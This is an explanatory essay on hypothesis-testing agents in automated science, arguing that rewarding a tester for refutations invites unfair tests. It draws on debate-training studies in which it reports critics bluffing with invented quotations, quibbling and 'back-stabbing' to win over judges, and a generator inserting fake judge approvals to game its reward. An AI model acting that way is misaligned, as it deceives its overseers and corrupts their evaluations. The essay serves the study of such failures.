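# Unfair tests in automated science: what happens when the agent that tests hypotheses is rewarded for refuting them

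## How do discovery agents divide proposing from testing?

Automated science uses machines to form hypotheses, work out what they predict, run experiments and interpret the results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to programs of the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. He credits Adam, a robot that worked on yeast genetics, as the first machine to discover something new by carrying out the whole cycle. Adam stored competing hypotheses as statements in logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, and then updated the probability of each hypothesis.

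Newer systems mostly use language models where Adam used logic, and often several of them. Each runs as an agent, a program that has a goal, plans its own steps and uses tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or sometimes a laboratory instrument. The cycle has hardly changed. An invented hypothesis will illustrate it from here on: "compound K slows the growth of bacterium B by at least 20% in broth at 37 °C".

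1. Propose. An agent finds that K resembles a known antibiotic and puts the hypothesis forward.
2. Design a test. Grow some flasks of B with K and some without, all at 37 °C, and decide beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis.
3. Run the test.
4. Interpret the result. Suppose the flasks with K grew only 9% slower. Perhaps the hypothesis is false, or perhaps K broke down in storage.
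5. Revise. Drop the hypothesis, narrow it, or repair the experiment and go round again.

This discovery loop has three roles. The proposer puts forward hypotheses, and the tester designs tests for them. The arbiter, which can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, decides whether a test is admissible and what its result means. Many systems also have a critic, which argues against a claim but may not design any experiments.

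### Three systems that split the work

A developer can create a critic by prompting a general-purpose language model with written instructions to look for faults, or by training a model with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A prompted critic may be too harsh or too soft, but prompting does not make it progressively more so. Training can make a critic progressively harsher or softer, depending on which behaviour scores highly.

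Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of agents, all running on the company's Gemini model, that produce hypotheses mainly for the life sciences. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a Reflection agent criticises them as a "virtual peer reviewer". A Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in simulated debates to decide which deserve attention, and a Meta-review agent uses these debates to improve later rounds. Most of the system's computation goes into verification, which means checking claims against the literature and databases. Human scientists still test the hypotheses at the bench, and Nature Asia, reporting on the paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, notes that its authors want a scientist always in the loop. Google DeepMind's description mentions no reward for the Reflection agent.

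*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the loop, because it studies AI models and its experiments are computer programs. One agent proposes hypotheses and another turns each hypothesis into an experiment. A Verification Agent then checks that the reported results come from completed runs, and if the results support the hypothesis, it repeats the work with other methods, datasets or models. If something is wrong, an Iteration Agent decides whether the fault lies with the hypothesis or the experiment, with the help of a separate review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and sends the work back to the agent responsible. Few systems define this arbiter role so clearly. In the case studies, all four agents, including the critics, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 prompted with system prompts that Wang and colleagues have published.

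The third system, AHOIS, controls a real optical instrument in which a fibre scrambles laser light into speckle (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*). One agent, Boxue, proposes hypotheses and also writes the experimental plans. Another agent, Duzhi, is the critic and may only ask questions. It may expose a hidden assumption or offer a counterexample, but it may not plan. A human supervisor can veto or correct at set points.

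In one episode, Boxue proposed that the speckle coming back from an object carries a usable code for what the object is. Duzhi asked whether the signal was anything more than variation in total brightness. Before any attempt to read the code, Boxue responded with three criteria: different objects must give different readings, the readings must vary in many independent ways, and they must use a decent part of the detector's range. The measurements met all three. Duzhi's question clearly improved the test, but the agent defending the hypothesis also wrote the criteria, and in fairly loose terms.

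Going by how their makers describe the roles, none of the three critics earns anything when a hypothesis falls.

### Why not let the proposer set its own tests?

Designing a test involves many choices. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which an Experimenter agent receives a hypothesis in plain language and a dataset, then picks the variables, the factors to control for and the statistical test. Someone who wants a hypothesis to survive can make such choices so that the test is unlikely to refute it. For K, it would be enough to use a dose that harms any bacterium, or to give the comparison flasks richer broth. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if a system gets its score from surviving hypotheses, training will favour whatever makes them survive.

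A single score can also weaken a research loop in a less obvious way. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a system that optimises agreement between simulation and experiment. When a material performs much worse in the lab than in simulation, such a system might discard the material, even though the mismatch is a reason to improve the simulation.

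A separate tester can have the same incentive. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) improves a testing agent by rewriting its instructions over many rounds, without changing the underlying model, and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's score goes up. The score is the share of known-true hypotheses that the agent's experiments confirm. It includes no false hypotheses, so a tester that confirmed everything would get a perfect score. On unseen tasks, the finished agent confirmed 65.9% of the true hypotheses. POPPER, an earlier system that validates hypotheses by trying to falsify them (*ULTRADISCOVERY*, 2026), confirmed 41.7%. Qian and colleagues take the gap as a sign that many of POPPER's experiments ran properly but were ineffective. That may be right, but a stricter tester would also confirm fewer hypotheses, and a test set containing only true hypotheses cannot distinguish between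 the two explanations.

The published figures don't suggest that the agent became more lenient. Over the rounds of rewriting, the share of hypotheses confirmed rose from 39.5% to 66.9%, but most of that gain seems to come from fixing code, since the share of experiments that ran at all rose from 51.6% to 100%. If each hypothesis had one experiment, the confirmed share among experiments that ran fell from about 77% to 67%.

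A single loop that both proposes and tests hypotheses isn't always lenient with them. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated research loops tend to drift into improving their metric and stop testing the ideas behind the experiments. The paper's own loop, which studies how simulated four-legged robots navigate, records each prediction on a card that cannot be changed afterwards. In two runs, one with a component that stores the user's research taste and one without, the loop falsified about three quarters of its own hypotheses. Both runs used the cards, so the comparison cannot show that the cards were responsible for this rate.

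In another arrangement, the agents that propose theories also test them, but they compete with each other. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) gives each of two rival theories an agent that designs an experiment that should favor its own theory, so the two agents are biased in opposite directions. The system accepts an experiment only after checking that it can distinguish the two theories with the planned number of participants.

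Separating the tester from the proposer is one of several ways to avoid easy tests, and probably the most natural. It raises the question of what the tester should be rewarded for.

### The opposite failure

Suppose the designers, worried about easy tests, give the tester a refutation reward each time a hypothesis fails one of its tests. The tester then has no incentive to make its tests easy, but it does have an incentive to make K fail whether or not K works. For instance, it could grow B at 45 °C or use too few flasks to detect a real effect.

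King considers science a good field for AI partly because the physical world does not try to deceive the scientist. Rewarding the testing agent for refutations partly removes this advantage, because the proposing agent learns about nature only through experiments chosen by an agent that gains when the proposer is wrong or appears to be.

A test can go wrong in two ways:

| | The hypothesis is true within its scope | The hypothesis is false |
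|---|---|---|
| **It survives** | Correct survival | False survival |
| **It is rejected** | False refutation | Correct refutation |

The phrase "within its scope" matters because the hypothesis about K covers only broth at 37 °C. It can still be true if K does nothing at 45 °C, so rejecting it on that ground would be a false refutation. Easy tests produce the opposite error, false survival. Zeng and colleagues point out that an automated laboratory can easily produce false refutations even without a bad incentive, by reading a drifting calibration, a noisy detector or a botched run as evidence against a theory.

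The significance level of a statistical test is the chance, fixed in advance, that the test will report an effect when there is none. By convention it is often 5%. Power is the chance that the test will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect exists.

Suppose the hypothesis is true and K slows the growth of B by 25%, while growth rates in flasks under identical conditions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15% of the average. The tester grows three flasks with K and three without. Chance alone can produce large differences between such small groups, so to keep the significance level at 5% the tester must disregard any slowing of less than about 20%. The observed slowing will exceed that threshold in about 65% of experiments, which means the power is about 65%. A tester that reports every result below the threshold as a refutation will therefore reject this true hypothesis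 about one time in three. With twelve flasks in each group, the threshold falls to about 10%, the power rises to 99%, and false refutations from this source almost vanish, but a tester rewarded for refuting hypotheses has no reason to ask for the extra flasks.

The significance level only partly prevents false hypotheses from surviving. If K has no effect, one test in twenty will still show a significant one. If K slows growth by 10%, the hypothesis is still false, because it claimed at least 20%, but the twelve-flask test will show a significant slowing about half the time. An arbiter that treats a significant result as survival will then let the false hypothesis survive.

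People are also less likely to notice when a system drops a true hypothesis than when it keeps a false one. A false hypothesis that survives will usually be tested further, because people build on it, but the system may never return to a true hypothesis it has dropped.

### Has anyone trained a tester on refutations?

Rewarding an agent for refuting hypotheses is attractive for several reasons. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and easy to produce, while refutations remain slow and resource-intensive, so an automatic refuter would be useful. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to search actively for ways a claim can fail. A count of refutations is also convenient to train on, because counting failed tests requires no answer key. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*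 (2026) names two other natural sources of reward for such agents, benchmarks with checkable answers and the verdict of a language model acting as judge, and notes that the existing benchmarks took a lot of human labour to build.

Even so, a brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no discovery agent trained with rewards for refuting hypotheses. The search could have missed one, and companies do not publish everything they train.

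The nearest case is a web search system. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Searcher, which proposes answers to hard factual questions, with Falsifiers, which look for evidence against those answers. In one run, the Searcher decided that the company described in a question was Alibaba. A Falsifier showed that Alibaba's listing year and two facts about its finance chief did not match the question, and the Searcher then found the right company. Across five benchmarks, the trained system averaged 64.7 points, compared with 52.8 without the Falsifier.

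The reward in this system depends on whether the final answer is correct, on progress through the intermediate steps, and on a language model's rating of each action, which can give credit for falsifying an *unsupported* hypothesis. Refuting the right answer earns nothing and puts the reward for a correct final answer at risk. Dou and colleagues can set up the reward this way because their training questions have known answers. A laboratory asking about K has no known answer, so if it rewarded an agent for the number of refutations, it would have no correct-answer reward to discourage the agent from refuting a true hypothesis.

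Other systems give the tester a different aim. *ATLAS* (2026) tries to work out how an unknown learning agent makes its choices. One component generates candidate models, and a second designs the experiment on which those models disagree most. The second component isn't rewarded for the failure of any particular model.

For now, the case against rewarding agents for refuting hypotheses therefore rests on an argument about incentives and on evidence from related settings, such as language models trained to win debates and human reviewers who decide what gets published.

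## When is a test unfair, and why would a rewarded tester choose one?

A good tester sets hard tests, and a proposer whose hypothesis fails one may well call it unfair. The argument about incentives therefore needs a definition of unfairness that doesn't include tests that are merely hard.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one agent to build mazes and another to solve them. When the builder was rewarded only for the solver's failures, it had an incentive to wall off the goal, and some of its mazes were impossible to solve. They then added a second solver and rewarded the builder for the gap between the two solvers' scores. Impossible mazes now brought no reward, because both solvers failed them, and the builder moved to mazes that were difficult but solvable. Solvers trained on those mazes got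 through an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for solvers trained against the builder that was rewarded for any failure.

Tests of hypotheses can go wrong in the same way. A hard test is one that a false hypothesis will probably fail. If a true hypothesis will probably fail it too, the test is unfair, and failing it is almost no evidence against the hypothesis. But a laboratory testing compound K has no second solver, meaning no compound already known to do exactly what K is hypothesized to do.

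### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists make progress by trying to refute theories. In *Science*, Popper (1957) took as his model Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. During the eclipse of 1919, astronomers photographed stars close to the sun and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. The prediction was risky because anyone who didn't know Einstein's theory would have expected a different result, and a clear absence of the effect would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, and that every genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it.

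Taken alone, that last phrase describes a tester with a refutation reward reasonably well. But Popper worried about theories that cannot fail. He complained that Freud's and Adler's psychology could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. In his account, only a result that a theory forbids can refute it. This rules out some unfair tests, such as testing the hypothesis about K at 45 °C, where it forbids nothing. But his account gives no rule for how reliable an experiment must be before a forbidden result counts.

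Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, restated Popper's idea in terms of probability. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two requirements that data must meet before they support a hypothesis H:

1. H agrees with the data, so it passes the test.
2. If H were false, it would very probably not have passed so well.

Giving the comparison flasks richer broth breaks the second requirement, since K would then pass even if it did nothing. The two requirements protect against false survival but offer little protection against false refutation, because both concern a hypothesis that has passed. In Mayo's usage, "severely tested" always means that the hypothesis passed. Even a test that no hypothesis can pass fully meets the second requirement, since a false H would certainly fail it.

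Mayo treats refuting H as accepting the claim "H is false", which must itself pass a severe test. H must therefore have been very likely to survive the test if it were true.

In the earlier example, the flasks' growth varies by chance with a standard deviation of 15%. Suppose the flasks with K grow 9% slower, and the tester announces that K slows growth by less than 20%. If K slowed growth by 20%, an experiment with three flasks in each group would still show a slowing of 9% or less about 18% of the time, so the severity of the tester's claim is about 82%. With twelve flasks in each group and the same result, the severity is about 96%. If every hypothesis fails the test, the severity is zero.

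The power of a test depends on a threshold chosen before the experiment, whereas its severity also depends on the result. The two are easy to confuse, as the reviewer in The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* did at first.

A fair test therefore has to keep two error rates low, and research on software testing measures something close to both. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write tests for computer programs. Its "soundness error" is the probability that a correct program fails a test, and its "counterexample rate" is the probability that the correct program passes a test that a given wrong program fails. The paper proves that choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes very reliable as independent tests accumulate, provided the counterexample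 rate exceeds the soundness error. Otherwise the guarantee no longer holds, and running more tests may not help.

### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test meets four conditions: someone can carry it out, it stays within the hypothesis's scope, the tester fixes the criterion in advance, and the hypothesis is much more likely to fail if it is false than if it is true. A tester can break any of these with K.

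The tester could break the first requirement, feasibility, by asking for a ten-year trial with fresh flasks every day and counting the hypothesis as failed until the trial ends. The experiment might be excellent, but the test is unfair because it treats a missing result as evidence against the hypothesis. A rule about feasibility therefore also has to cover tests that nobody finishes.

Growing B at 20 °C on agar, a jelly, would break the second condition, as would growing it at 45 °C. The result at 20 °C would be useful to someone who hoped to use K on cool surfaces, but it couldn't refute the hypothesis.

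The third condition fails if K slows growth by 24% and the tester then decides that only 30% would matter. Even if 30% is the better standard, a tester who can raise the threshold after seeing the result can raise it above any result. This is probably the easiest kind of unfairness to prevent, because the tester can write the criterion down beforehand in a record that nobody can edit.

A test can fail the fourth condition without anything looking wrong. The test with three flasks in each group fails it because of low power. An uncalibrated reader can be a worse problem. Laboratories often estimate growth by using a reader to measure the cloudiness of the broth, and a badly adjusted one might give the same number for every dense culture. Flasks with and without K would then look alike whether or not K worked. The test depends on the auxiliary assumption that the reader works, which has nothing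 to do with K. The written plan could still specify the right broth, the right temperature, plenty of flasks and a fixed threshold.

A tester might also skip the experiment and object to the wording. For example, it might mark a hypothesis as failed because "growth" could mean the number of cells or their total mass. The tester could raise this nitpick just as easily against a true hypothesis as against a false one. The judge instructions in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) include a separate verdict for such cases. The defender wins if a critique is technically correct but concerns only very minor, stylistic issues.

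Some objections to wording are worth taking seriously. If K reduced the total mass of the cells but not their number, the hypothesis would be true in one sense and false in the other, and its proposer could claim success either way. Popper similarly complained that astrologers' predictions were too vague to be refuted.

People can also reasonably disagree about whether a test is fair. Suppose the tester uses a calcium-rich broth, and calcium binds K and stops it working. The temperature is 37 °C, the reader is calibrated, there are twelve flasks in each group, and the tester wrote down the criterion beforehand. The cultures with K grow as fast as the others. The proposer objects that everybody in the field uses "broth" to mean a standard broth, and the tester points out that the hypothesis doesn't specify one.

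Both have a case. If the hypothesis covers every broth, the test was fair and the hypothesis is false, but if it covers only standard broth, the test was out of scope. Running more flasks won't settle which reading is right. Asking about the tester's motive doesn't help much either, since a tester that picked this broth expecting K to fail there has still found a real weakness. It is probably best to keep the result and narrow the hypothesis. A tester rewarded only for refutations would get nothing for a narrowed hypothesis, so it has a reason to argue for the broadest reading of every claim.

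### What the tester earns

Suppose half of the hypotheses that reach the tester are true. A fair test fails 5% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, and the tester earns one point for each refutation. On average, a fair test earns

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.425 points.

Now suppose the tester has an unfair test that every hypothesis fails. The tester earns one point unless the arbiter disallows the test, which happens with probability q, so it earns 1 − q on average. The tester does better with the unfair test whenever 1 − q is more than 0.425, that is, whenever the arbiter disallows fewer than 57.5% of unfair tests.

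Deducting one point for each disallowed test reduces the tester's incentive to choose an unfair one. The unfair test then earns 1 − 2q points on average, where q is the chance that it is disallowed, so it earns more than the fair test only when q is below 28.75%.

Suppose a tester faces 100 hypotheses, 50 true and 50 false, and an arbiter catches half of the unfair tests but imposes no fine. With fair tests, the tester would refute 40 false hypotheses and, on average, 2.5 true ones. With unfair tests, it would refute 25 of each. Its reward would rise from 42.5 points to 50, while false refutations would increase tenfold and correct ones would drop by more than a third. A hypothesis that fails a fair test has about a 6% chance of being true, down from 50%. Failing an unfair test leaves that chance at 50%, so the money spent on the experiment is wasted even if the hypothesis happens to be false.

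The incentive gets worse as the proposer gets better, because a fair tester then has fewer false hypotheses to find:

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Average earned by a fair test | Unfair test pays better if q is below | The same, with a one-point fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.725 | 27.5% | 13.75% |
| 50% | 0.425 | 57.5% | 28.75% |
| 90% | 0.125 | 87.5% | 43.75% |

The same arithmetic applies to single hypotheses if the tester can guess which ones are true. If the arbiter catches half of the unfair tests and imposes no penalty, a fair test has a higher expected reward only when the tester thinks the hypothesis is less than 40% likely to be true. The tester therefore maximizes its expected reward by testing doubtful hypotheses fairly and promising ones unfairly. A sample of its work would include many good experiments.

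A tester can do this without understanding what it is doing. In a second experiment, Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to disturb the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and rewarded it when the robot scored low. They limited the adversary's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

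Xu and colleagues, who train models to write software tests, warn that rewarding tests without regard to soundness invites reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended job. Their training has two stages. The first rewards tests that a known correct program passes, but that reward alone tends to produce trivial tests. The second also requires that a wrong program fail the test. They don't start with the second reward because a weak model almost never earns it.

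In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one model write programs and another write tests for them. The test-writing model earned a reward partly for tests that the programs failed and partly for valid tests, which run, don't repeat each other and give the correct expected answer. The researchers varied the balance between these two parts and scored their smallest test-writing model by multiplying the accuracy of its tests by their success at detecting bugs. It scored 7.14 when the two parts were weighted equally, but 3.94 when only failures were rewarded, barely above the original model's 3.63.

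This result suggests that rewarding a model only when programs fail its tests is a poor way to teach it to write good tests, even when the training system replaces wrong expected answers with correct ones. Because of that replacement, a wrong answer could not make a correct program fail, so the result isn't a clean demonstration of a tester choosing unfair tests. A laboratory investigating K would not have this protection.

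### Would a good arbiter remove the problem?

The arbiter doesn't have to catch every unfair test, and the larger the fine for a disallowed test, the fewer it has to catch. In the original example, fair testing would earn the tester more points if the arbiter caught 60% of unfair tests with no fine, 30% with a one-point fine, or 6% with a ten-point fine.

This objection is probably right for some unfair tests. A simple check of the written plan should catch an experiment on agar at 20 °C nearly every time. But the tester can choose which kind of unfair test to set, so a high average catch rate doesn't help. If the arbiter catches 95% of out-of-scope tests and only 20% of tests with uncalibrated readers, training will favour uncalibrated readers. The relevant q is then 20%, at least where the tester has such a reader to use.

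The arbiter must also avoid disallowing fair tests. Suppose it wrongly disallows one fair test in five. With a one-point fine, a fair test then earns only 0.14 points on average, and the arbiter has to catch 43% of unfair tests instead of 28.75%. Such mistakes do more harm when fines are large. With a ten-point fine, they raise the required catch rate from about 5% to about 24%, and even a tester that sets only fair tests loses points on average, so it will do best by testing nothing if it has that option.

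A disallowed test must also use up the tester's turn. If there is no fine and the tester can submit a fair test afterwards, it loses nothing by trying the unfair one first, however good the arbiter is. With a one-point fine, the tester still does better by trying the unfair test first whenever q is below about 36.5%.

These figures are for a fixed q, but a tester in training will learn which unfair tests the arbiter misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that a critic trained against a weaker judge won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers, until they limited the length of its critiques. An arbiter that catches 60% of unfair tests at the start of training may catch far fewer by the end.

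Finally, the arbiter needs information that may not be in the plan. The plan gives the temperature, the type of broth, the number of flasks and the threshold. But to find out whether the density reader works, the arbiter needs the calibration records or a trial run with samples of known density. If the tester supplies those records, the arbiter has to check them too.

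## What did critics do when they were trained to win debates?

Debate training is close to rewarding refutation, because the critic gets more reward whenever a judge rejects an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Someone who can't check a difficult answer might still follow an argument about it, and the proposal relies on the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

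In the version that most resembles a proposer and a tester, training repeats four steps:

1. A generator answers a question.
2. A critic reads the answer and argues against it.
3. A judge, usually a weaker model, reads both and decides whether the answer is correct.
4. The generator receives a reward of r, which is higher the more the judge favours its answer, and the critic receives 1 − r.

If the answer is correct, a critic that admits this will probably earn no reward, while a critic that raises a baseless objection might persuade the judge and earn some. The formula has no penalty for wrong objections.

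Earlier debate experiments gave debaters more similar roles. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave debaters answers to defend, half of which were wrong. Training improved the judge's accuracy, but no debater had the permanent job of objecting.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The same model served as both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and solved about two thirds of the problems itself. The generator solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

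The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Both players could reason privately before writing, but the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. The researchers used the true answers to measure progress but not to set rewards.

In preliminary runs the critic won by writing at length, so the main runs penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic still became less honest about correct answers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the generator really had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers.

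The quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but a critic could still earn more by quibbling than by conceding. If conceding earns nothing, a quibble that wins one vote in eight is worth 0.125.

After training, critics behaved the same way under two opposing prompts. One prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The reward could also override bad instructions, as when a generator told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead. A laboratory that rewards its tester for refutations probably can't make it fair just by instructing it to be fair.

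In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained the critic on the true answers. The critic learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for labelling solutions correctly. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

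### What the generator gained

Despite all this, the critic was useful. When the generator was trained without one, it learned to exploit the judge by adding comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

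With a critic, this form of reward hacking didn't appear late in training, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The generator's peak accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of this two-point gain, because the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

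Their transcripts show why a hostile critic can help. In one problem, the generator found a minimum using a value that the variables could never reach, and the critic identified the error in a few sentences. In another, the generator's solution was correct, but the critic claimed that it contained a contradiction about a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

The second outcome depended on a judge that could do the algebra. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply to the critique restored its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, although both players also resorted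 to bold text and capital letters.

### When the critic beat the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, with a less encouraging result, in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, complaining for example that a correct solution was "not sufficient as a proof".

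In the longer version of the debate, the critic replied again after the generator's rebuttal. It learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the generator could no longer respond. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab. With the weaker of two judges, agreement between verdicts and true answers fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. With the stronger judge, it fell more slowly and by less.

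The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, very roughly 550 words |
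| Judge during training | Accurate for longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct answers |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. This fits the incentive calculation, in which unfair tests become more attractive as the proposer improves.

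The length limits probably matter too. When Kenton and colleagues imposed none, their critic also came to dominate the game, and they regard exploiting the judge as the default result of debate training with current models. They therefore disagree with Wells and colleagues less than you would expect from the two titles. Neither experiment varied the differences between the two set-ups one at a time, so it is unclear how much the judge, the problems and the length limit each matter. Wells and colleagues also used only one random seed, so their curves could partly reflect chance.

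They blame the spurious critiques on two features of their own rules. The critic gains only from rejection, with no incentive to be honest, and it speaks last.

The generator could improve while the judge was getting worse because the generator learns by comparing its own attempts. It needs correct answers to do better than wrong ones, even if both do badly. As an invented example, suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. A correct answer still succeeds four times as often as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers.

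Verdicts that are good enough to train a proposer may be far too unreliable for a laboratory to use in deciding which hypotheses to keep. If the laboratory's arbiter rejected 60% of true hypotheses, including the one about compound K, the laboratory would stop working on most of its real discoveries.

### Critics that were free to agree

Trained critics were already reporting nonexistent bugs before these experiments. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to point out faults in code written by language models. Such a critic can catch more real bugs by reporting more possible ones, but it will usually report more imaginary bugs too. How many it should report depends on how harmful it is to miss a real bug compared with reporting an imaginary one. The reward 1 − r gives the critic no incentive to limit its reports, because it gets the same reward for an imaginary bug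 that the judge believes as for a real one.

A critic that is free to agree behaves differently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied critics that could endorse or dispute an answer. They tested five pairs of models, without training them, and measured how well a weaker judge labelled answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles with and without a critic.

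For three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with a judge that heard only the generator's defence of its own answer. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. The judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct answers hardly changed. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers and seldom invented faults.

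The Gemini critic behaved in roughly the same way at the start of training, when it often conceded. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the critic's later hostility came from the reward rather than the role itself.

For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge stopped checking for itself. One of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, worked through the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues later described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

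Critics should be rewarded for objections that a judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails, and not for disagreement in general. For K, a trial run would settle the objection that "the reader gives the same number for every dense culture." Wells and colleagues' critic won with complaints much like "the evidence is insufficient," which a judge can't check.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating many responses and keeping those that scored best. Improving the generator against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and they call training the two together essential. If Gould and colleagues' result holds for a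 wider range of tasks, a laboratory could use a competent critic without ever rewarding it for refutations, which would avoid much of the problem.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Asking for specific objections can also fail, because sometimes an argument is wrong but no critic can locate the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020.

Suppose a dishonest debater splits a claim into 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to challenge one step, it will pick the false one only 1% of the time. A judge who requires a specific objection will usually accept the false conclusion.

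*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still divides the claim into steps, but the other, the estimator, now gives each step a probability of being correct instead of having to find the flaw. In the example, it can give every step 99%. The prover can't easily show that these estimates are wrong, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the prover tries the same trick again on one of the steps, the estimator's probability in that simple case is off by at most 1/100², or one in ten thousand.

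The protection comes from a mathematical proof about what debaters with limited computing power can distinguish, which doesn't guarantee that trained language models will find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou designed their rewards to match the theory, but they titled their paper *When Debate Fails*. They describe their work as the first end-to-end implementation with language models and reinforcement learning.

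A tester can cause the reverse problem by demanding proof that would take too long to gather. Suppose a good experiment shows that K slows growth by 25%. Without knowing of any fault, the tester can reply that any of 100 assumptions could be false, including those about the purity of K, the strain of B and the thermometer, and count the hypothesis as failed until the proposer has checked them all. At two days per check, that would take 200 days.

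The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment sometimes did a small version of this. If it couldn't find an error, one of its prompts instructed it to avoid saying that the solution was correct and to direct the judge to the part that deserved most attention. In one debate, it identified no error but asked the judge to examine a piece of calculus carefully. The calculus was correct, and the judge ruled in the generator's favour after the generator explained it.

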